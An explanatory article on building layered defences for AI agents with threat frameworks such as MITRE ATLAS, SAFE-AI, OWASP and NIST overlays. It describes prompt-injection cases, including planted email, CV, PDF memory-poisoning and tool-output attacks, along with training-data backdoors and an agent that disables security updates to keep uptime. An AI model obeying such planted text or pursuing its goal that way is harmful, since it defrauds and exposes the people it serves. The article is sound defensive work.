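# Using a threat framework to build layered defences for AI systems

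## What a threat framework is and why defences are layered

A threat framework is an organised catalogue of the ways people attack a certain kind of system and the ways such systems fail. Engineers compare a design with the catalogue to see which attacks the design protects against and which it leaves open. They then choose controls, which are measures that prevent, limit, detect or reverse harm. They usually combine several different controls so that one failure does not expose the whole system, a practice called defence in depth. Controls that act at the same place, such as the network, the identity system or the AI model, form a layer.

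Threat frameworks and layered defences are older than today's AI systems, but they matter again because companies now give language models tools. An agent is a model that pursues a task by choosing and using tools over several steps. It takes instructions in ordinary language, and some of the text it reads comes from strangers.

### An email assistant and its boundaries

Suppose a company builds an assistant that reads a person's incoming mail, summarises it, searches older messages for context and sends replies. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses almost the same example, called Email-Bot.

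The assets, or things worth protecting, include the contents of the mailbox, the power to send mail in the owner's name, and the access token, which is the digital key the assistant uses to connect to the mail server. The mailbox contains password-reset messages, so anyone who reads it can often take over the owner's other accounts.

Anyone who knows the email address has the easiest route of attack, since the assistant reads whatever arrives. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) gives the example of a friendly note asking the assistant to forward the owner's password-reset emails to a certain address and then delete them. Other attackers include a thief with the owner's password and the supplier of a malicious add-on tool, though the small design here leaves add-ons out.

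A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. The assistant has four trust boundaries, and each can have one control.

| Boundary | What can go wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Owner to assistant | Somebody else gives the orders | Sign-in with a passkey |
| Incoming mail to model | A message contains instructions aimed at the model | A classifier that screens each message |
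| Model to mailbox | The model collects more than the task needs | A token that opens only recent mail and no password resets |
| Model to outside recipients | Private content leaves the mailbox | Code that holds any message to a new address until the owner approves it |

The sign-in is a form of authentication because it establishes who or what is making a request. The last two controls in the table handle authorisation, the separate decision about whether that party may do what it requests. The narrow token also follows the principle of least privilege, which gives each party only the access its task needs.

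The controls also differ in how they reach a decision. The token's limits and the hold on new addresses are deterministic controls, which ordinary code enforces and which give the same answer for the same input. The classifier is a probabilistic control, which relies on a model's judgement and so misses some cases. The owner who approves a held message can fail in a different way, and Meta warns of users who confirm a warning without reading it.

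If Willison's note arrives hidden in spam, the sign-in does not stop it, because the owner really did sign in. The classifier may flag the text. If it doesn't, the model may request the password resets, but the mail server will reject the request because the token does not cover them. The model may then try to send the attacker some other private message, but the code will hold it because the address is unfamiliar.

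In this attack the mail server always receives a valid token. The token does not show whether the owner wanted the request or a spammer planted it, so stronger authentication alone would not have helped. *Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) describes a broader version of this problem, in which agents act for users, other agents or whole systems, and user tokens and service accounts may not fit these arrangements well.

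### Threat models and threat frameworks

The description of the assistant is a small threat model, meaning an account of one system's assets, attackers, entry points and assumptions. A threat framework is general, so a team can consult it while writing the threat model for each system, mainly to catch attacks the team had not thought of.

An article in Infosecurity Magazine connects the two through the four questions of the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles by practitioners. The questions are what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. A catalogue of attacks mostly helps with the second question, and the article concludes that a taxonomy alone is not enough. With the email assistant, the team can learn from a catalogue that attackers steal data through an agent's tools, but only the team can find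 out that its own token gives access to ten years of mail.

Frameworks also differ in what they sort. STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created in 1999 and Microsoft popularised, sorts threats by the kind of security failure they cause. Its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

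MITRE ATLAS sorts attacks by what the attacker is trying to achieve. MITRE (2023), an American non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. The 2026.07 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, which are aims such as initial access or exfiltration (getting stolen data out). Each tactic includes techniques for achieving that aim. Each technique has a maturity grade, such as feasible, demonstrated or realized, so a team can rank established attacks ahead of speculative ones.

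OWASP, an open community for software security, keeps two ranked lists. One covers the most critical risks to applications built on language models. For its 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) checked the experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection comes first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency means giving a system more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. The other seven entries include supply-chain risks, poisoned data and unbounded consumption of resources.

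The second list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), covers ten ways agents go wrong or are compromised by attackers, including goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, memory poisoning and cascading failures. It includes a known incident for most of them.

MAESTRO sorts threats by the part of an agent system in which they arise. It calls these parts layers, and a layer may contain no controls. Huang's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025) introduced MAESTRO with seven layers, from the foundation model at the bottom to the marketplace of agents and users at the top. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, has ten layers in three operational domains.

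The same piece of spam lands in a different place in each scheme.

| Framework | What it sorts by | Where the spam attack falls |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Kind of security failure | Information disclosure, and arguably elevation of privilege, since a stranger gains the owner's access |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's aim | Initial access by email, collection from the mailbox, exfiltration by reply |
| OWASP list for language models | Risk to the application | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency |
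| OWASP list for agents | Way an agent goes wrong | Goal hijack, then tool misuse |
| MAESTRO, seven-layer version | Part of the architecture | Goal manipulation and tool misuse in the agent ecosystem, data theft in data operations |

The STRIDE entry would be much the same if a burglar had copied the mailbox from a stolen laptop. This generality makes STRIDE easy to apply but not very informative about AI, and Huang criticises it for omitting data poisoning, adversarial inputs and interactions between agents. The ATLAS entry breaks the attack into stages at which a control could interrupt it, but doesn't specify which control to use. MITRE's separate SAFE-AI work does this by mapping techniques to controls.

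Narajala and Narayan argued in 2025 that ATLAS, the OWASP list for language models and MAESTRO tended to treat models as isolated components or offer only general guidance, and so missed the risks that arise when a system combines autonomy, long-term memory and tools. That criticism applies less now. OWASP published a list for agents in December 2025, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, wider coverage of agents and a switch to monthly releases. A team that checked its design against ATLAS a year ago has therefore not checked it against the current catalogue.

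### Why a model does not separate instructions from data

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, often hidden in material the model reads for some other purpose. Unlike jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to break its own rules, the prompt injection in the email case is an attack on the user.

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a program inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the command does. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never interprets the text as a command.

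Models have no such cure. For this reason, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A language model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from all those before it. The developer's rules, the owner's request and the stranger's email all sit in that sequence. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text saying to approve the candidate, the request and the hidden text affect the prediction in the same way.

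Developers try to restore the distinction between instructions and data. They train models to rank instructions above anything in the data that resembles an instruction, mark which passages are data, and run detectors over incoming text. These measures make attacks succeed less often. But the marks are just more tokens in the sequence, and training only makes a model tend to favour the real instructions, whereas a database engine enforces the distinction as a rule. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

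A better comparison, on this view, is the confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should ask what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call. The answer is the blast radius, the most damage the compromised component could do. For the email assistant, that means everything the token gives access to and everything the send function allows.

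The design therefore has to rely more on deterministic controls around the model. David C reports a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more privileges than the stranger. Any such design leaves some residual risk, and if the owner cannot tolerate it, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

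### Three properties that should not meet

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of conditions under which prompt injection does the most harm: the agent has access to private data, takes in content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. When all three hold, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the agent fetch the data and send it out. This attack fails if any one of the conditions is removed.

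The email assistant has all three by its nature. People can give them to other agents by accident when they use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect tools from different suppliers through small programs called MCP servers. A single server can be enough. Willison points to GitHub's own, which could read public issues that anyone may file, open private repositories and create pull requests that leaked the private material.

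Meta's Agents Rule of Two turns the warning into a design rule and widens it. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Willison's version left out actions that "change state", such as deleting files or making a payment. An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

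The rule allows three designs for the email assistant. The assistant can read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A but makes it much less useful. It can work without real private data, which removes B but suits little beyond a test environment. Or it can send only to trusted recipients, or after the owner has checked the draft, which restricts C. This last design, which the fourth control in the earlier table follows, is probably the one most owners would accept. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. For example, an agent may browse the web first and access internal systems afterwards, provided that it loses the ability to communicate before it accesses them.

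Willison identified a weakness in the rule within days, in *New prompt injection papers*. The rule treats the combination of A and C as safe, but an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without touching any private data. For example, a planted instruction could make it post abuse under its owner's name. Willison conceded that an exception for this combination would fix the problem but make the rule less simple. Meta says that the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it, and that designs which satisfy the rule can still fail. The rule does not cover hallucinations, ordinary agent mistakes or the less serious results of prompt injection, such as a false summary. The three properties are best used as a warning that danger is greatest when an agent has all three, though some danger remains when it has only two.

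### The arithmetic of layers

Defence in depth began as a military idea, in which a defender prepares several positions one behind another instead of relying on a single line. Nuclear engineers applied it to reactors, where the fuel cladding, the pressure vessel and the containment building each hold back radioactive material. Computer security specialists adopted the term and the assumption that any one barrier will sometimes fail.

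How much protection a second control adds depends on how often both controls miss the same attack. Suppose each control misses a share p of attacks. If their failures are independent, so that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, both miss an attack with probability p². At a miss rate of 10%, that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

Failures are seldom independent. Their correlation, written ρ, is 0 when a miss by one control carries no information about the other and 1 when both miss exactly the same attacks. To bring it into the sum, count each control's result as 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each result then has variance p(1−p), and the covariance of the two is the probability of a joint miss minus p². Correlation is covariance divided by variance here, so rearranging gives

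P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1−p).

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055. The pair misses 5.5% of attacks, more than five times the 1% that independent controls would miss. The second control still catches 90% of all attacks, but it misses 55% of those that get past the first, which are the only attacks it is needed for.

Two classifiers trained on similar examples will probably have correlated failures, because their training data lacks the same kinds of wording. A classifier and a rule about recipients fail for unrelated reasons, so it helps to mix kinds of control, whereas a third filter of the same type may add little. Real values of the correlation ρ have to come from testing, as in Anthropic's measurements of its combined misuse filters.

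Even a correctly measured joint rate is an average over some collection of test attacks, and an attacker has no reason to choose from that collection at random. For example, one test attack in ten might be of a hard kind. Suppose each control misses about 74% of the hard attacks and 3% of the others, and the two fail independently within each kind. Each control then has an average miss rate of about 10%, and together they miss about 5.5%, just as before. But an attacker who has learned which kind is hard can send only hard attacks and get past both controls about 54% of the time, so an accurate test report of 5.5% would still badly mislead the owner.

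Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1−q)ⁿ. At a joint miss rate of 1%, an attacker has about an even chance of getting at least one email through after 69 attempts. At 5.5%, it takes 13. Resending the identical message may achieve nothing, but rewording it takes little effort and the attacker can learn from each failure, so later attempts may well be more likely to succeed than the formula assumes. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can rephrase without limit. Willison is blunter about products that advertise a 95% catch rate, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

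Rewording an attack does not get it past the rule that holds mail to new addresses, because the rule does not depend on wording. The attacker must find a path that the rule does not cover. Willison lists several, such as a web image whose URL carries the stolen text to the attacker's server when the assistant loads the image. The percentage of attacks stopped is a poor measure of such a control, because it stops every attempt along the paths it covers and none along the paths its designers missed. A threat framework is useful for finding those missed paths.

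David C advises developers to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because an attacker will probably need to refine an attack, and failed calls can reveal an early stage of it. If the email assistant stopped reading strangers' mail after five blocked attempts, an attacker facing the 5.5% miss rate would have about a 25% chance of success before the cut-off. But any spammer could then disable much of the assistant by sending five emails that get blocked.

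## MITRE SAFE-AI: from a list of attacks to a list of controls

A team that has found the gaps in its design still has to choose controls to fill them. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes attacks mainly from the attacker's side, so in April 2025 Kressel, Perrella and colleagues at MITRE published *SAFE-AI*, a companion for defenders. It matches attacks from ATLAS with security controls that US government agencies already use.

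The controls come from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST groups the controls into families and gives each control a code. AC-06, for example, is the least-privilege control in the access-control family. Authentication has its own family, IA, so an agency that follows the catalogue decides how to identify people separately from what to let them do. SAFE-AI selects 100 controls, including 7 from IA and 17 from access control.

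Federal agencies generally choose controls by following NIST's Risk Management Framework, a seven-step procedure for securing and approving a system. When SAFE-AI came out, NIST had not yet revised its control catalogue for AI, and Kressel and colleagues warned that assessors used to ordinary software might miss threats specific to AI. In one of their examples, a model changes after it handles tax or health records, and the agency must treat the model itself as sensitive because somebody may be able to extract the records by prompting it.

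### Four elements and three steps

SAFE-AI divides a system into four elements:

- Environment: the infrastructure, network, computing power and storage on which the system runs.
- AI platform: the application software, the AI software and the operating system.
- AI model: the program and algorithms that turn an input into a prediction, a recommendation or new content.
- AI data: the data that developers use to train and tune the model.

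An agency must address each risk in at least one element. The same control may appear under several elements, with a different check for each. For least privilege, for example, an assessor checks what permissions the model's plugins have when looking at the platform, and who has access to the training set when looking at the data.

The steps of the Risk Management Framework are Prepare, Categorize, Select, Implement, Assess, Authorize and Monitor. SAFE-AI changes only Prepare, Select and Assess. In Prepare, the agency names AI experts, reconsiders how much AI risk it will tolerate, adds AI threats to its organisation-wide risk assessment, and checks whether the controls its systems share are suitable for AI. In Select, it looks up the relevant threats in SAFE-AI's tables, picks and adapts controls, assigns them to elements, and records the result in the system's security plan. In Assess,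 the assessors use a bank of interview questions for each control and element. An agency that uses a cloud company's model must also work out which parts of each control the company carries out and which parts the agency must carry out itself.

Most of the hundred controls already appear in NIST's baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a failure would do low, moderate or high harm. SAFE-AI lists 78 of the hundred in the moderate baseline, seven only in the high one and fifteen in none. An agency with a moderate-impact system should therefore have most of these controls in place already, and its main new work is to apply them to models and datasets. One of the fifteen outside the baselines is SI-20, tainting, which here means marking a model or dataset so that its owner can later tell whether somebody has taken a copy.

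### Poisoned training data in SAFE-AI's tables

SAFE-AI's central table has forty rows, one for each threat. Each row gives the concern, the controls under each of the four elements, the residual risk and a related ATLAS technique.

One row covers data poisoning. An attacker may tamper with an outside dataset before the agency acquires it, or break in and alter the agency's stored data. The attacker may aim to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a certain trigger and then gives the output the attacker wants. The row lists these controls, and the questions come from the report's interview bank.

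| Element | Controls selected | What an assessor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | SC-07, boundary protection; SC-08, protection of data in transit | How do staff monitor and control traffic at the system's outer connections? |
| AI platform | None | No question |
| AI model | SC-08 | How does cryptography reveal changes to a model in transit? |
| AI data | AC-14, limits on what people can do without identifying themselves; CM-07, least functionality; SC-08; SI-04, monitoring; SI-10, input validation | What authentication does access to the training data require? How does the system detect poisoning, including poisoning before the agency acquired the data? How does the agency check that nobody has tampered with the data? |

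Most of these controls protect data that the agency already holds or is moving. They do much less against a dataset that was poisoned before it arrived. SAFE-AI's expected answer on input validation mentions hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It can show that the training data is the data the agency approved, but if that data was already poisoned when the agency approved it, the hash will still match.

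The question about poisoning before acquisition is therefore the hardest one in the row. The report's sample answer leaves a blank where the method should go. The interview bank has a fuller answer elsewhere, under monitoring for the model element, which is to prepare a test set that people have checked, compare the model's results with the expected ones, trace deviations to their source and alert the security office. But the data-poisoning row does not include monitoring for the model element, so a team working from this row alone will miss that advice.

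Other rows fill some of the gaps. The row on training-data suppliers adds controls on provenance (where the data came from and who has changed it), purchasing and staff training. The model-poisoning and bias rows cite the same ATLAS technique as the data-poisoning row. A team does better to start from that technique and read every row that cites it, then add the supplier row, which cites a different technique.

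Under residual risk, Kressel and colleagues warn that the trusted data an agency uses for comparison may be incomplete or unlike the data the system receives in use. This weakens the test-set method in particular. A team that does not know the trigger is unlikely to include it in the test set, so a model with a backdoor can pass. They add in the supplier row that a trusted source may have been compromised without knowing it.

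The controls for the email assistant described earlier are also scattered across rows. For indirect prompt injection, SAFE-AI selects six controls, all on the platform. They include least privilege, which covers the assistant's narrow token, and input validation, which covers its classifier. The rule that holds mail to new addresses is a form of information flow enforcement (AC-04), which SAFE-AI lists under a different threat, the disclosure of sensitive information. A team that read only the prompt injection row could leave out the control that stopped the stolen message. SAFE-AI does acknowledge in that row that the controls offer limited protection, since injected text may come from any source the agency does not control.

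### NIST's own overlays

NIST itself has since begun to adapt its catalogue for AI by developing overlays. An overlay is a version of the catalogue for one technology or setting, with selected controls and advice on applying them. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five use cases: adapting and using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. Predictive AI here means systems that forecast or classify, such as software that scores loan applications.

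The project started in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. In October 2026 NIST renamed it COSIS, because an executive order of 29 September required federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The five use cases stayed the same, and NIST did not change documents it had already issued.

An annotated outline from NIST (2026), which the agency prepared for a workshop in January, divides the work into five volumes.

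| Planned volume | Subject | Draft text on the project page, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NISTIR 8605 | Overview and method | Annotated outline |
| NISTIR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Annotated outline with eleven sample controls |
| NISTIR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | None |
| NISTIR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | None |
| NISTIR 8605D | Single agents and groups of agents | None |

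NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes for public comment by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. After NIST's 20 October update, the project page still had only the January outline and a concept paper from August 2025. An agency building an AI agent at that time had no draft overlay to work from, and the volume on agents is planned last.

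The method resembles SAFE-AI's but starts from NIST's own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It maps each attack to controls, identifies which ones an organisation should already have under the moderate baseline, and adapts the controls to the use case. Six of the eleven sample controls, including one that calls for threat modelling, fall outside that baseline.

The sample entry for least privilege shows how SAFE-AI adapts a control. It extends the rule from people to software, including AI agents. It suggests a separate identity for each training pipeline, each service that runs a model and each monitoring agent, and it restricts every service account to particular datasets, models and computing resources. Authenticating each pipeline under its own identity lets an investigator see which one changed a dataset. The restrictions are a form of authorisation and limit what a pipeline can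 change even when its identity is genuine.

Another sample entry is less convincing. It recommends checking incoming data for system commands much as one would for SQL injection, the comparison that David C calls dangerous for language models. The outline concerns predictive AI, and the check may be adequate for the first of its two scenarios, in which a model uses sensor data to predict when machines will fail. The second scenario is the screening of job applicants' CVs. If the screening system relies on a language model, the check could easily miss a hidden plain-English instruction to approve the candidate.

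NIST asked reviewers to point out gaps and suggest controls that are not in SP 800-53. It has not assumed that the existing catalogue is sufficient for AI.

### A grid of layers and time scales

SAFE-AI's elements show where a control belongs, but not how long an attack can stay hidden. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds this second dimension, which matters for an agent that keeps memories between conversations.

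Chu searched four databases for work published between January 2021 and April 2026, found 1,634 records, and kept 116 after removing duplicates and unsuitable papers. Chu then placed each paper on a grid by the part of the agent it dealt with and how long after an attack is planted the harm occurs.

The grid has seven layers. The foundation layer is the trained model, the cognitive layer is the agent's reasoning and planning, and the memory layer is what the agent stores. The tool execution layer covers the agent's actions, and the coordination layer covers its dealings with other agents. The ecosystem layer includes the packages, models and MCP servers the agent depends on, and the governance layer covers logging and accountability.

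Across the top are four time scales:

- T1: the harm follows within a single call to the model.
- T2: the attack persists across turns but takes effect within one session.
- T3: the attacker plants something in one session that takes effect in a later one.
- T4: sessions set no limit on the delay. The attack may be a backdoor in the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), or a slow drift in behaviour with no single cause.

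Chu illustrates T3 with an invented help-desk agent. A customer attaches a PDF with tiny text telling the agent to remember that it should approve this customer's refunds above $500 without checking. The agent stores the instruction and answers normally. Six weeks later it retrieves the memory during another request and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. Each session looks routine in its log, so a monitor that examines one session at a time would probably miss the connection. SAFE-AI's poisoned dataset with a hidden trigger belongs under T4. Chu cites experiments in which standard safety training failed to remove such triggers.

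Some papers fit more than one cell, so the 116 papers produced 144 placements. Research clusters around immediate attacks on the model and its tools, with 13 placements in each of those two cells. Only nine placements, or 6.3%, fall in the six cells that combine the top three layers with the two slowest time scales.

Chu made a similar grid for defences and found none in seven of the 28 cells. Three of those seven cells have documented attacks. The cells without defences include those for T3 attacks on the foundation layer, T4 attacks on tools, and both T3 and T4 attacks on the ecosystem.

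The general pattern is more reliable than the claim about any particular cell. Only 18 of the 116 papers are on defences, so if each covered a single cell, at least ten cells would have to be empty. The search also left out most vendor advisories, talks at hacker conferences and defences that companies use without publishing them. Chu coded the papers alone and does not claim that any cell count is more accurate than plus or minus one. An error that small hardly matters in a cell with 13 papers, but it could change whether a cell counts as empty.

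When a paper was hard to place, Chu chose the lower layer and the faster time scale, which reduces the number of papers in the corner that the survey describes as neglected. Chu also admitted 26 recent papers with few citations because they dealt with thinly studied areas, which has the opposite effect. The corner's share stays below 9% in Chu's own sensitivity checks, so it does seem to have received little study.

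Chu also argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack at another. If a detector reads data from only one layer and an attacker places a payload only in a different layer, the detector receives the same input with or without the attack. This reasoning holds only if the payload never changes anything at the detector's layer, and useful attacks generally do change something there. The refund instruction sits in memory but causes a loss only when the agent acts on it, and a fixed rule that sends every refund above $500 to a person would stop it at that point. A control elsewhere may therefore stop an attack in a cell with no defence, so an empty cell is a reason to trace the attack forward and look for the point where another control would catch it.

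### How far a mapping can be trusted

The strongest practical argument for these mappings is that agencies can use them with their existing staff and procedures. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* points out that many organisations already use SP 800-53 controls and know how to plan and assess them. Kressel and colleagues give the same reason for leaving most of the assessment process unchanged. A shared code such as AC-06 also lets an engineer, an assessor and a cloud supplier discuss the same requirement without first agreeing on terms.

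Mappings can also expose gaps, including those in an earlier mapping. In *Securing Agentic AI with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, Metin, Karaca and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 studies of attacks on agents and defences against them. They sorted the findings using an OWASP guide to agent threats, then mapped them to the Cybersecurity Framework's six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Under recovery, they note that an agent's backup may contain poisoned memories, so a recovery plan must include a way to clean the memory or return to an earlier version of the model. SAFE-AI's data-poisoning row has no recovery control. Its backup control appears only in a separate row on the limits of backup systems, and the interview question for that control covers methods and schedules but not whether the copies are clean.

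A threat's label can also lead defenders to the wrong control. Chu describes three attacks that OWASP labels prompt injection, each needing a different defence. If an attacker plants false documents in a collection that the model searches, the defence is to check stored documents. If a compromised agent passes a jailbreak on to other agents, the defence is to control messages between agents. The third attack uses a computer search to find a string of characters that makes a model ignore its safety training, and defending against it requires changes to the model or its training. SAFE-AI avoids some of this confusion by assessing each element separately, though its prompt injection rows place nearly all their controls on the platform.

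Any printed mapping also goes out of date as new attacks appear. SAFE-AI reproduces an ATLAS matrix with 14 tactics, two fewer than the July 2026 release. NIST's overlays were behind schedule by October. A team can reduce the delay by comparing each new ATLAS release with its own copy of the table, but it will itself have to choose controls for the new techniques.

Even an up-to-date table would not show whether the controls work. SAFE-AI's interview bank records which method an agency uses, but for most controls it sets no standard for that method. Two agencies could each name a tool for detecting poisoned data, even if only one of the tools finds any. Kressel and colleagues include penetration testing among their controls, but they report no trial of whether systems that follow SAFE-AI suffer fewer successful attacks. There may not yet be a way to measure how well controls stop slow attacks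 on agents, since Chu found no benchmark that tests T3 or T4 threats.

Filling several cells also doesn't guarantee several independent defences. In the data-poisoning row, protection in transit appears under three of the four elements. If the same administrator manages the encryption keys for all three, one stolen password may defeat all three. SAFE-AI directly addresses one common cause of failure, which is insiders. Nine rows besides the one on insider threats mention them under residual risk, because a person with legitimate access can get past access controls on any element. But the table gives no estimate of how often two controls miss the same attack.

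People who build and use these mappings concede some of this. SAFE-AI has a column for residual risk, and NIST tells organisations to use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like, so an overlay is a starting point that each team has to adapt. Metin and colleagues accept that new threats may have appeared since they searched the literature in August 2025 and that their framework needs testing in practice, but they argue that its structure is durable and can accommodate later research.

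That answer is fair for their six functions, which are broad enough to cover almost any new threat but therefore give little help in choosing a particular control. SAFE-AI's elements are more specific and fit agents less well. "AI data" includes only the data for training and tuning a model, so the help-desk agent's memory has no element of its own, and the team must decide which of the data questions to ask about it.

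## A procurement agent: keeping identity, permission and approval separate

SAFE-AI separates identifying people from deciding what they may do. Agents make that separation harder to maintain because they act on someone else's behalf, often through tools that other companies wrote. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published jointly with five other national cyber agencies on 1 May 2026, discusses this problem at length. The other five are the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

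The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories.

| Risk category | What goes wrong | Example in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | An email assistant can write to any inbox |
| Design and configuration | Builders grant access carelessly or check it only once | A list of permitted resources is out of date |
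| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way or follows an attacker's instructions | An agent with the goal of maximising uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a result and others accept it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish why an action happened or who is responsible | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment and leave fragmented logs |

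The agencies mainly advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Paying suppliers is not a low-risk task, so an organisation that followed this advice strictly would not build the procurement agent in the agencies' own first example. But the agencies also explain how to protect high-impact actions, which suggests that they expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than they recommend.

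### How a minor tool gains control of payments

In a hypothetical example, an organisation uses an agent to manage purchase approvals and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the procurement agent uses and inherits all the agent's privileges. The attacker can now change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert, because the audit log records these actions as a trusted agent's normal work.

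The damage the tool could cause depended on everything the agent could do, but the organisation probably thought of the tool as minor because it did so little itself.

A more specific version shows where controls could interrupt the attack. Suppose the minor tool converts currencies, and the agent is handling a €48,000 invoice from a regular supplier on behalf of one of the company's buyers. The attacker uses prompt injection, making the converter return an exchange rate followed by a claim that the supplier has changed banks and an instruction to update the account number before paying. The agent follows the instruction and sends the change to the finance system.

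In a careless design, the finance system checks only whether the request comes with a valid key. A better design separates five questions:

1. Which agent is asking?
2. For whom is it acting?
3. Is this request allowed now?
4. Must a person approve it?
5. What goes in the log?

In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions. They put identification, authentication, authorisation and auditing under separate headings, and treat acting on a person's behalf as an authorisation problem.

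### Which agent is asking?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want developers to give each agent a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The company creates a pair of keys when it sets up the procurement agent. The agent's software keeps the private key, and the company enters the public key in a registry with the agent's approved role. To contact the finance system, the agent signs a fresh piece of data with the private key. The finance system checks the signature against the public key and refuses any agent or key that is missing from the registry. The agencies also recommend mutual authentication, so the agent checks the finance system's certificate before sending anything.

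With these checks in place, the finance system rejects any call an attacker makes directly from the converter's server, because the converter has no key for that system. If all the company's tools and agents shared one key, the same call would succeed.

After an agent proves its identity, it usually receives an access token to present with each request. Many tokens work for anyone who holds them, and so do API keys, which are fixed passwords for programs. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that people often leave both unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief can use a stolen credential until it expires, so a token that lasts ten minutes is much less useful to steal than a key that lasts a year. The six agencies therefore recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete.

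A company can also tie a token to its rightful holder. NIST mentions one method, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession. The token contains a fingerprint of the agent's public key, and the agent must sign each request with the matching private key. A thief who copies only the token can't produce the signature.

None of this stops the fraudulent change of account, because the attacker has not stolen the key or the token. The genuine agent signs the request and can get a new token whenever the old one expires. The agencies also suggest attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code. That would not help either, because the attacker changed what the agent read, not its code.

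### For whom is it acting?

OAuth is a standard for giving software limited access to a service without giving it the user's password. One extension, token exchange, lets an agent obtain a token that identifies both the agent and the person it acts for. With the procurement agent it works as follows:

1. The buyer signs in, and the company's authorisation server issues a token for the buyer.
2. The agent proves its own identity with its private key and receives a token of its own.
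3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorisation server and specifies the service it wants to use and the access it needs.
4. The authorisation server checks the company's rules and issues a new token.
5. The finance system verifies the new token before it acts on the request.

The new token has these main fields.

| Field | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Subject, the person who delegated the task | The buyer |
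| Actor, the party making the request | The procurement agent |
| Audience, the only service that should accept the token | The finance system |
| Scope, the permitted actions | Read invoices, prepare payments, edit supplier records |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue |

The standard defines the format of the token but leaves the company to decide how much access to grant. A sensible rule is to grant only actions that are open to the user (U), open to the agent (A) and required by the task (T), so the scope should contain no more than U ∩ A ∩ T. In the example, the buyer may approve payments but the agent may not, so the scope excludes approval.

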